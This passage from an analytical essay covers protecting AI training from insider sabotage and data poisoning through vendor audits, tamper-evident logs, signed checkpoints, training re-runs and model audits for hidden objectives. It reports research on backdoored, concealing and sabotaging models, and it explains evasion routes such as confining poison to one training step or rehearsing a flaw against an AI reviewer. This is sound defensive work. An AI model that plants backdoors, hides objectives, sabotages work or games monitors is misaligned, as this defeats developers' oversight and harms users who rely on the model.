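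Vendors can also mix in test items whose correct answers they know. These work best for ratings, where a contractor has to judge items that somebody else chose. If 2% of the items are tests and he distorts 50 ratings without knowing which items are tests, there is a 64% chance that he distorts at least one test. But if he distorts only ratings about one company's products, the tests can catch him only if some of them concern those products. Tests also become less effective as workers learn to recognise them.

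In duplicate labelling, two people rate the same item without seeing each other's answer. Honest people often disagree, so a single difference proves little. But if a contractor disagrees with others on 20% of items in general and on 60% of those about one company, an auditor should take a closer look. *AI Product Security* (Isaac and Reno, 2023), a primer by two Ericsson employees, similarly advises looking for unusual data that keeps coming from a few contributors. It notes that this check may not distinguish an attack from an innocent change in the data.

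The same primer suggests training on a random subset of contributions from a very large community. If a developer uses a random half of what it buys, a saboteur who needs 250 items in the final dataset has to submit about 500. But the developer pays for twice as much data as it uses, so this is practical only where contributions are cheap.

Duplicate labelling fails if one person controls both accounts, but unannounced checks can help. An inspector can visit a labelling office and compare the people at the desks with the staff list. For contractors who work from home, an auditor can make a short video call at a random time and ask them to explain something they wrote that week. The call could expose someone who has rented another person's account or who pastes in chatbot answers without reading them.

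A developer can do little to audit a vendor unless their contract allows it. The contract needs to give the developer the right to draw its own samples, make unannounced checks and see who wrote each item. It should also require the vendor to keep records for several years and to put the same terms in its subcontracts. The developer can also hold back part of the payment until the audits are over, which gives the vendor more to lose.

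### How the data industry is organised in 2026

Early chatbots relied on thousands of workers who wrote sample replies and rated the models' answers. Developers now also pay lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists to describe in detail what good work in their field looks like. Mercor, one of the largest vendors, started in 2023 as a recruitment platform and moved into training data because AI developers kept asking it to find experts. Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI.

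Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. It has since raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation and says its network has more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

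A worker may be several steps away from the developer whose model she trains. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer, under the name Katya, who had lost work to AI. She answered an advertisement from Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewed her. She signed a contract and agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and criteria for judging answers. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client".

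Each task took hours, and other people reviewed the results at a later stage. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Her next offer from Mercor came on a Sunday, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed.

Her account suggests that the industry does have checks. The slow pace of the work also offers some protection. At two hours per item, one person working full time would need about three months to write 250 items, though the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a saboteur might need far fewer. But a manager with access to the finished batch could alter 250 in a day. To detect that, the developer would need a fingerprint of each item, taken when the contractor submitted it and kept in a log that the vendor's managers can't edit.

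### How subcontracting weakens audits and penalties

Repeated random checks are less effective when projects are short. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. If auditors checked a random 1% of them (300 people) every week, someone who worked all year would have a 41% chance of being checked at least once, but someone who worked for two weeks would have only a 2% chance. Auditors of short projects do better to sample the finished work, which remains available after the worker leaves.

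A contractor who doesn't know the client can't know the client's audit rate either. For the audits to deter her, the vendor and any recruiter or subcontractor in between have to tell her about them. But keeping the client anonymous also makes it harder for a foreign government to poison a particular company's model, because it can't easily tell its recruit which projects to join. It would do better to recruit a manager at the vendor, who knows the clients' names.

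Penalties also get weaker further down the supply chain. If a vendor closes a contractor's account, the contractor may find similar work at a competitor the following week, and suing someone abroad over a few hundred dollars of work would rarely be worthwhile. Experts who use their real names have more to lose. A lawyer caught poisoning data, for example, could lose the right to practise as well as data work that pays $400 an hour.

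The vendor also risks losing business. 茄子 reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor after a cyberattack through Mercor's software suppliers in March 2026, and that the work had not resumed by late July. Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from AI developers, so the risk of another pause should give it a strong reason to check its contractors, but also a reason to hide what it finds.

A developer can try to correct this in the contract. Suppose a vendor finds poison in a batch it has already delivered, and the developer's audit has a 22% chance of finding it. A vendor that cares only about money will report the poison only if doing so costs less than 22% of what it would lose if the developer found it first. The contract should therefore set a small penalty for poison that the vendor reports promptly and a very large one for poison that it hides.

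Developers may buy from the same vendor, so one saboteur could affect several of them. Developers could protect one another by sharing the names of contractors whom auditors have caught, but a false alarm would keep an innocent person from getting work across the whole industry. Sharing will also be harder if vendors serve developers in rival countries. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

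Vendors are also starting to sell products that an auditor can't check by reading a sample of items. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software environments in which a model practises tasks. A single change to the scoring program in such an environment can affect every attempt the model makes there. With k at 1, a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including that change, so developers have to audit these products as code.

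## Auditing code, training runs and finished models

Auditors can read an entire code change, which is rarely possible with a dataset. They review the change weeks after a colleague approved it, so they can also see what it did. They can train one small model with the change and another without it, and compare the two.

An auditor can also check the reasons given for settings, the numbers that control a training run. They include the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the model's weights, and the share of the data from each source. Suppose an engineer doubled one website's share from 1% to 2%, citing an experiment in which the change made the model better at coding. The auditor can't tell the engineer's motive from the number, but he can repeat the experiment. If coding doesn't improve, he has reason to question the engineer, although small experiments often give different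 results by chance.

The auditor needs records to verify that the approved version of the code is the one that ran and that the machines used the declared data, because reading a code change does not show either.

### Logs and signed checkpoints

A tamper-evident log is a list of events that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. Each new entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If an insider changes the entry for 3 March, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so he has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. Whoever runs the log's server could do that. The company should send the latest fingerprint to an outside firm every hour, so that an insider has at most an hour to alter an entry unnoticed.

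Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar and issued false security certificates for Google's websites. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates, where website owners can look for certificates they did not request.

A log protects an entry only after it has been written. An engineer who controls the program that writes the entries could record one data file and load another, so a team that has no part in training should control that program.

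The company saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and the log should include a fingerprint of each one. A checkpoint of a frontier model can take up terabytes, but its fingerprint is only 64 characters long. The training machine signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone who later loads the file can confirm that it is the same one. If an insider swaps in a poisoned model, this check fails immediately, so the company doesn't need a random audit to catch the swap.

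Forethought's note on data poisoning suggests that signing checkpoints would close a gap. Its author suspects that frontier companies test their trained models for hidden aims but don't reliably stop anyone from replacing a widely used model afterwards. If so, an insider's easiest route to a secretly loyal model is to train one separately and swap it in, without poisoning any of the company's data. Signatures would stop the swap but not poison that entered earlier, because the machine signs poisoned checkpoints as well as clean ones.

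### Re-running parts of a training run

An auditor can't tell from two signed checkpoints alone what happened between them, but can load the earlier one, repeat the training with the recorded code and data, and compare the result with the later one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed this as a way for governments to check that companies and other countries obey rules on large training runs. The developer keeps the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints, and the inspector repeats only a few segments of the run.

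A dishonest developer might try to work backwards from a finished model and invent records that fit it. To counter this, Shavit proposes making developers commit to fingerprints of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't know how the run will go. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) also calculate the run's random seed from the fingerprints of the data, and the seed determines both the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Anyone who later changes one character of one example gets a completely different order, which won't fit the checkpoints. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies commitment to fine-tuning, with published fingerprints of the dataset, the starting model and the settings.

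The problem is easier inside a company, because the suspect is usually one employee who can't rewrite the archive. Company auditors can also see data and weights that the company would hide from a foreign inspector.

How much of the run do they need to repeat? The formula for finding poisoned documents in a sample applies here too, with f as the share of segments they re-run and k as the number that an insider has altered. For a chance p of hitting at least one altered segment, they need

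f = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/k)

| Altered segments | Share to re-run for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 13% | 37% | 60% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 11% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

Re-running 1% of a training run costs about 1% of the original computing bill. For a $100 million run, re-running enough random segments to have a 90% chance of including at least one altered segment costs $2.3 million if 100 segments were altered, and $37 million if five were. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%, so random re-runs are practical only against tampering spread over much of the run.

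Data poisoning could be confined to a single training step. The 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens. A recent 1.6-billion-parameter model was trained on 4.7 million tokens per step, so all 250 would fit into one of its roughly 85,000 steps. Auditors who repeated 1% of the steps would have only a 1% chance of repeating that one, though a backdoor planted so abruptly might fade during the rest of the run.

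Choi and colleagues therefore look for low-compute ways to choose which segments to repeat. In experiments on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, they secretly added data to one of 18 segments. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it confirmed the difference. The additions had to be quite large to be detected, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more of a different kind. They acknowledge that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would escape detection, and that their method can't yet detect backdoors.

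Their other test uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. An auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it. This exposes faked checkpoints and data that somebody left out of the training, but not data that somebody secretly added, because the auditor doesn't know which text to try. When the auditors test 1% of the data, these extra checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the training.

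Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared code and data produced the recorded model. If an insider put poisoned data into the declared dataset, every segment will still match. Re-running is still useful because it forces the insider either to declare the poisoned data, which gives data auditors a chance to sample it, or to hide it, in which case a re-run may not match the recorded model.

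The method fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model learns from scores for its own attempts at tasks, so nobody can commit to the data beforehand. Choi and colleagues exclude such training from their protocol. A company could instead save the attempts and rerun the approved scoring program on a random sample of them. If the new scores differ from the recorded ones, somebody may have altered the program during the run.

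Auditors also can't repeat a run they don't know about. Shavit suggests that chips save copies of the weights in their memory at random times, for inspectors to collect later. He estimates that inspectors would need to make about 770 chip inspections a year at a country or company with 100,000 chips to have a 90% chance of exposing a very large secret run within a month. For a run the size of GPT-3's, they would need to make about 24,000. An insider who fine-tunes a poisoned copy of a model uses far less computing power than either of these runs, so the company would do better to compare the jobs on its machines with a list of approved ones.

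### Why an honest re-run may not match

Two runs with the same code and data usually end with slightly different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain that computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A training chip splits long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently.

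One solution is to set a tolerance. The auditor repeats an honest segment several times, measures how much the results vary, and investigates only larger differences. A narrow tolerance causes false alarms, but a wide one lets a saboteur make changes that go uninvestigated, like the thief at the Luch institute who stayed within its allowance for lost uranium. Choi and colleagues warn that an attacker might insert a backdoor through weight changes too small for their method to detect.

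The alternative is to make training repeat exactly. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did this for the 1.6-billion-parameter model mentioned above. They fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of random numbers, and published a fingerprint for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a home computer and should get a bit-for-bit identical result. Because the check doesn't have to allow for small differences, even a tiny undeclared change would show in the step where it happened.

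The training cost about five times as much as an ordinary run on the same 48 chips. At that ratio, a $100 million run would cost $500 million. For the same money, a company could train the model normally and then repeat the entire run four times, although the repeats would match only approximately.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) report much lower overhead. After each update, their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights in a signed log, and it repeats a random 1% of updates during the run. Training a two-billion-parameter model on two chips took at most 19% longer. The software detected nearly all secret additions, removals and substitutions of data in amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning.

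There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly through the run, which is the easy case in the table above. Their software also runs its checks on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it, though an insider with administrator access would have a strong motive to try. The cost may also differ for frontier runs, which use many thousands of chips.

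Cryptographers can in principle prove that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it. According to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs still take a lot of computation and are difficult for large models. Liu and Sharma cite a proof method that takes just under a second per update for a model with ten million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would need more than a day per update. Secure chips that certify the code they run are much faster, but *OVIG* cites known attacks on them.

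### Testing the finished model for hidden aims

A hidden behaviour ends up in the finished model no matter how an insider plants it, so a good enough test of the model would make up for gaps in all the earlier checks.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and other researchers, most of them at Anthropic, ran such a test and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this investigated the model, and three worked it out. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to it, which is another reason to keep old datasets.

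AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country, and had been trained not to confess. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which produced many different openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

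Success varied widely around those averages. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour, and much less often on models trained on examples of it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so today's best models would probably do better. On the other hand, it had ten guesses each time and was told there was something to find. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

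In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and included two clean versions without this training. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. The agent's own summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because they obscured a few damning conversations among thousands of slightly odd ones. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

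These saboteurs were overt, as the paper's title indicates. Nobody had trained them to hide, and they misbehaved in ordinary coding tasks. A backdoor with a secret trigger is harder to find by prompting. If the trigger is three words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and an auditor who tried 1,000 a second would need more than 30 years to try them all. Auditors can instead look inside the model for traces of a trigger, but in *AuditBench* the tools for looking inside models were less useful overall than the best prompting methods.

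An insider may also be able to run the company's audit on a model of his own and keep adjusting the model until it passes. Forethought suggests that companies may need to keep some details of their audits from people who could do this. Shavit similarly notes that inspectors can build up a secret collection of tests, while the developer has to commit to his records without knowing what the tests are. To deter sabotage, a company can announce that it tests every finished model without revealing how.

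A model audit also can't identify who planted a hidden behaviour. Suppose an audit finds 58% of hidden behaviours, and investigators use logs to identify the right person in half of those cases. The saboteur then has a 29% chance of being caught, about the same as if auditors found 30% of flaws in code and always knew who had written them. Better logs would deter him as effectively as better tests, because both raise his chance of being caught.

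### False alarms and accusations

Finding anomalies is easier than recognising sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, and the best AI models probably did better.

At one level of suspicion, the human auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged work and 31% of the honest work. About half of the work in the experiment was sabotaged, so most of these flags were right. At a company, sabotage would be much rarer. Suppose auditors with the same error rates examine 10,000 pieces of work, of which 1% are sabotaged. They would flag 51 of the 100 sabotaged pieces and 3,069 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 1.6% of their 3,120 flags would be right.

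A flag from such an audit therefore raises the chance that the work was sabotaged from 1% to 1.6%, which is too little to justify accusing anyone. If only one piece of work in 10,000 were sabotaged, about one flag in 6,000 would point to real sabotage. An honest engineer whose work went through ten such audits would have a 98% chance of at least one flag, if the audits were independent.

False alarms weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. The formula for the insider's decision assumed that honest people lose nothing. Suppose instead that everyone whose work is flagged is punished and loses L, and that the company audits everything. If d is the share of sabotage that auditors flag and h is the share of honest work they flag, an insider who tampers gets (1 − d)B − dL on average, and an honest one gets −hL. Tampering pays when

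B > L(d − h)/(1 − d)

With d at 51%, no false alarms and an L of 4, audits would deter anyone with less than about 4.2 to gain. A false-alarm rate of 31% would lower that threshold to about 1.6. If the false-alarm rate equaled d, audits would deter nobody, because honest people would be as likely to be penalized as saboteurs.

The remedy is to treat a flag as a reason for a second check. Repeating the same kind of audit achieves little, as the table shows for the 10,000 pieces of work. The better check in the table's last row catches 80% of the sabotage that reaches it and wrongly flags 1% of the honest work.

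| | Sabotaged work still flagged | Honest work still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first audit | 51 | 3,069 | 1.6% |
| After a second audit of the same quality | 26 | 951 | 2.7% |
| After a better second check | 41 | 31 | 57% |

If the company punishes only people whose work fails both the first audit and the better check, it catches 41% of saboteurs instead of 51%. But by the same formula, it deters anyone with less than about 2.7 to gain, compared with 1.6 when it punished everyone whose work was flagged. Deterrence improves because honest people are almost never punished.

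Even then, 43% of the people still under suspicion would be innocent, so the company would need more evidence before dismissing anyone.

These figures assume that errors in the two checks are independent, so the second check should use different evidence, such as login records or a re-run of the training segment. The second auditor shouldn't know why work was flagged, and should receive flagged and unflagged work mixed together, so that they can't assume there is something to find.

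Meanwhile the company can keep the suspicious change out of the next model, but it shouldn't yet record the flag in the engineer's personnel file or report it to the engineer's manager.

The same arithmetic applies when governments screen their own employees. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined polygraphing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a test more accurate than it thought real polygraphs were likely to be. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail, so only one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

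The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in security screening. Ana Montes, the analyst who spied for Cuba, passed one in 1994. The council accepted, however, that polygraphs might deter some people, or lead them to confess, if they believed in the test. Belief in audits could have the same effect, but staff at an AI company would soon notice if the audits kept flagging honest colleagues.

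The human auditors studied by Shenoy and colleagues flagged sabotaged work only 1.6 times as often as honest work, while the hypothetical polygraph flagged spies five times as often as innocent people. A company that would hesitate to dismiss someone over a failed polygraph should therefore be much more hesitant to do so because a single audit flagged their work.

### Measuring auditors with planted defects

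All these calculations need a detection rate, but real sabotage is too rare to estimate one from. The company can instead plant harmless defects and count how many its auditors find, as it can with code reviewers. The trained saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment served the same purpose as planted defects in an audit of finished models.

Software engineers have long done this with ordinary bugs. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed adding known errors to a program before testing it. If testers find half of the planted errors and five real ones, the program probably had about ten real errors. This works less well when real defects are rare. If auditors find half of the planted defects and no real sabotage, there could still be a single backdoor that they had an even chance of missing.

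Small tests give very rough estimates. If auditors find six of 20 planted defects, the estimated detection rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. At 12%, audits could never deter an insider with the 20% threshold used in the earlier examples, while at 54% they could deter him by covering less than half of his work. If auditors find 60 of 200, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%. A company that audits 20 changes a month and plants one defect in each of four would need more than four years to plant 200, so it may have to run extra audits just for testing.

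The testers should put the defect only in the auditors' copy of the work, after the random draw, so that it never reaches a real model. If the auditors compare the approved code with the code that ran, the testers have to alter the auditors' copies of both. The test also has to stay secret, which the mock attacks at the Y-12 weapons plant did not.

Testers should record each planned defect in a sealed entry in a tamper-evident log before the test. Otherwise, if auditors found an insider's real backdoor, the insider could persuade a friend on the testing team to say it was a drill. Auditors should treat everything they find as real until the testers open the entry.

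Tests with planted defects probably overstate how well auditors detect real sabotage. The testers have less time and less at stake than a spy would, and they may draw their ideas from the same list that the auditors use. It helps to recruit testers from several teams, including engineers who know the training code well, and to record the results separately for each kind of defect. Testers should also note whether the auditor called the defect suspicious or just a bug. The tests can't show whether the auditor could have proved who planted the defect unless the testers also fabricate login records for the auditor to trace.

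The same programme can measure false alarms. Nearly all the work without a planted defect is honest, so the share of it that auditors flag is close to their false alarm rate. Measuring both rates matters because auditors under pressure to find more planted defects can do so by flagging more work overall.

The company can also announce its measured detection rate alongside its audit rate. It should publish the overall figure only if it is high enough to deter insiders, and keep the breakdown secret. If auditors find 40% of planted defects but none of those in settings files, an insider who learned this would know to hide a defect in a settings file.

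## What AI companies and governments now require

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises random audits of its engineers' work in its main published safety policies. In public, both companies write mostly about access controls, monitoring and the behaviour of their models. Either may run such audits and tell only its own staff, which would be enough to deter them. Announcing an audit rate and a measured detection rate would be new for an AI company.

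### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" plan

Anthropic's plan to monitor its development work comes closer to auditing insiders. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to keeping central logs of all critical AI development work. AI would search the logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It would also look for training data that conflicts with the constitution, a public document on how the company's Claude models should behave.

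Anthropic ties this plan to a threshold, which it would meet if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or if AI were doubling the pace of progress. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company wrote that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

The logging was not finished by then. Anthropic's public roadmap still listed it as an open goal on 19 October, with a target date of 1 January 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). The company describes the goal as "moving toward" full coverage, and it treats roadmap goals as public targets rather than firm commitments. It gives manipulation of training by insiders, as well as theft, as a reason for the plan.

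Until October, Anthropic also had a goal that was more like a random audit. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), the company intended to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with Claude's constitution that Claude itself could detect. The review found nothing that other checks had not already caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later re-run on a sample of training data flagged nothing.

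Stopping the review after clean results was reasonable for a data quality check, but clean results are not a good reason to stop a deterrent. This review probably would not have worried a careful insider much, since poisoned data can look harmless to an AI judge. Insiders now know that the review is not routine, although they can't know when the company might run it again.

Anthropic has made more progress against people who alter a model after training. By October it had a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

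Anthropic's promises about insiders have changed over time, and it keeps a public record of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it listed security measures that it planned for more dangerous models but did not commit to. They included requiring several people to approve access to model weights, mandatory review of production code, a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks, and fake model weights as bait for intruders.

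In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. A revised footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic could still defend against these people, but it no longer had to be able to stop them to meet the standard. Eight days after the change, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 security is mainly meant to prevent the theft of model weights, so even the older version committed Anthropic to little protection against sabotage.

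In its current policy, Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate research, a developer would have to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use that access to help cause a catastrophe. The case would have to cover people who modify models without permission. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive, but it does not commit to meeting the standard unilaterally.

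### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers insiders in one short entry. The company screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and monitors its systems for unusual activity. Several people must approve access to the weights of unreleased models.

The company also hires outside auditors for a standard security examination called SOC 2 Type II. Auditors in such examinations usually work from samples. For example, they might pick 25 code changes from the past year and check that somebody approved each one. This resembles a random audit, but the auditors do not judge whether the code contains sabotage.

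OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is about containing models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes the main measures. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape from their isolated environments. It monitors everything its most capable research models do, and each model must pass a safety review before employees can use it more widely.

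These measures might still make sabotage harder, because OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of models that involve tools. That would include an insider telling a company agent to weaken a data filter. But a monitor built to catch models that disobey instructions may not flag one that is following an employee's instructions.

Some OpenAI employees have raised concerns about weak security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in November. After talks with leaders and the board, some believed that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. One source said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against both insiders and outside attackers,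 and that its recent actions showed this protection was working. Most of the complaints were about how much people could read, which can help a saboteur find a weak spot, though he would still need permission to change something.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published safety frameworks in 2025, which treated security mainly as protection against theft. Google DeepMind graded its security levels by how hard they make it to steal model weights. Meta planned to restrict its riskiest models to a small number of experts. xAI aimed to stop motivated attackers without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared many developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is internal and external oversight of whether a company carries out its policy. This oversight could easily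 miss individual changes made by an engineer.

xAI has had a public case of tampering, although it did not involve training. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. The company said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, and had got around code review. It promised to publish the prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Users noticed the change quickly because the answers were so strange. A dormant backdoor would have given them no such warning.

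### Reading everything or auditing a few

Random audits may seem unnecessary if Anthropic completes its logs and AI examines every critical action. If a model could review a code change and related records for $10, reviewing 1,000 changes a month would cost $10,000, while 20 deep audits at $20,000 each would cost $400,000. AI can also connect events that the auditor of a single change would never see together. For example, it might detect that an engineer studied a filter's code one evening and, a week later, added a website that only just passed the filter.

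The main weakness of review by an AI model is that an insider who can run the same model with similar instructions can test his flaw on it beforehand. Even if the model flags four out of five versions, he will need only five attempts on average to find one that passes, which might take an afternoon. Rehearsing for a human auditor is much harder, because the auditor may repeat the insider's experiments and ask him unexpected questions.

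Suppose the AI flags 60% of bad changes by insiders who have not tested them, 5% of bad changes by insiders who have, and 1% of honest changes, or about ten honest changes a month. Auditors examine every flagged change closely and can prove sabotage in half of the bad ones, because the flag shows them where to look. Without a flag, they find 30%. The insider has to tamper with one of the month's 50 most sensitive changes, such as those to data filters and scoring code.

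| How the company checks its changes | Chance of catching an insider who has not tested his change | Chance of catching one who has |
|---|---|---|
| AI reads everything, and people audit about ten flagged changes | 30% | 2.5% |
| 20 random audits across all 1,000 changes | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 20 random audits among the 50 sensitive changes | 12% | 12% |
| AI reads everything, and people audit about ten flagged changes and ten random sensitive ones | 32% | 8% |

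With these numbers, AI review works much better than random audits against a careless insider, while audits work better against a careful one, but only if they concentrate on sensitive work. The mixed plan does reasonably well against both, although 8% is still too low to deter the insider in the earlier examples, whose threshold was 20%. The results depend heavily on how much the insider gains from testing. A company that kept the reviewer's instructions secret and logged private use of the same model could rely more on AI review.

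An insider can't test whether his change would get past an AI reviewer that doesn't exist yet. If the company keeps its logs, it can have every new model reread the logs of all past changes. At $10 per change, rereading a year's 12,000 changes would cost $120,000, about as much as six deep audits.

Random audits would still be useful because they examine work that the AI reviewer passed. If an insider weakened the reviewer, it would raise fewer alarms, and managers might take that as a good sign. Auditors who kept finding serious flaws in unflagged changes would know something was wrong. They can also look beyond the logs, for instance by inspecting a machine or asking an engineer why he wanted a change.

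### What the rules cover

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team that checks those controls. An outside auditor should assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

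Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies set deadlines in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

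The accord concerns what models do, and the companies did not promise to check who can alter their training data. An auditor testing the controls on alignment might still find an insider's backdoor incidentally, because a model with a backdoor is not behaving as its developer intended.

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories commit to protecting against insider threats. The code's measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased model weights, training in how to recognise insider threats, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. The data checks address data poisoning directly, but developers decide how much data to check and how to choose it. OpenAI's own list of measures against insider threats closely follows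 the code's but doesn't mention checks of training data, though the company notes that its list is incomplete. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. An engineer who swapped in a poisoned model would clearly be modifying weights without authorisation. The law applies less clearly to a contractor who writes poisoned training data, because he has permission to write data and the developer's own training run then changes the weights. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

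| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it reach insider tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Only where tampering shows up as a problem with a model's alignment |
| EU code of practice | No, but it is a way to comply with a binding law | Yes, including tampering with training data |
| SB 53 | Yes, though developers choose their own measures | Yes for unreleased weights, less clearly for training data |

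None of the three requires random audits of staff, but a company could use such audits to meet parts of all three, particularly the European check on training data.

### Who audits the auditors

The companies that signed the accord did not define who may audit them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but other industries have had the same problem.

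An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much it matters who picks and pays the auditor. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

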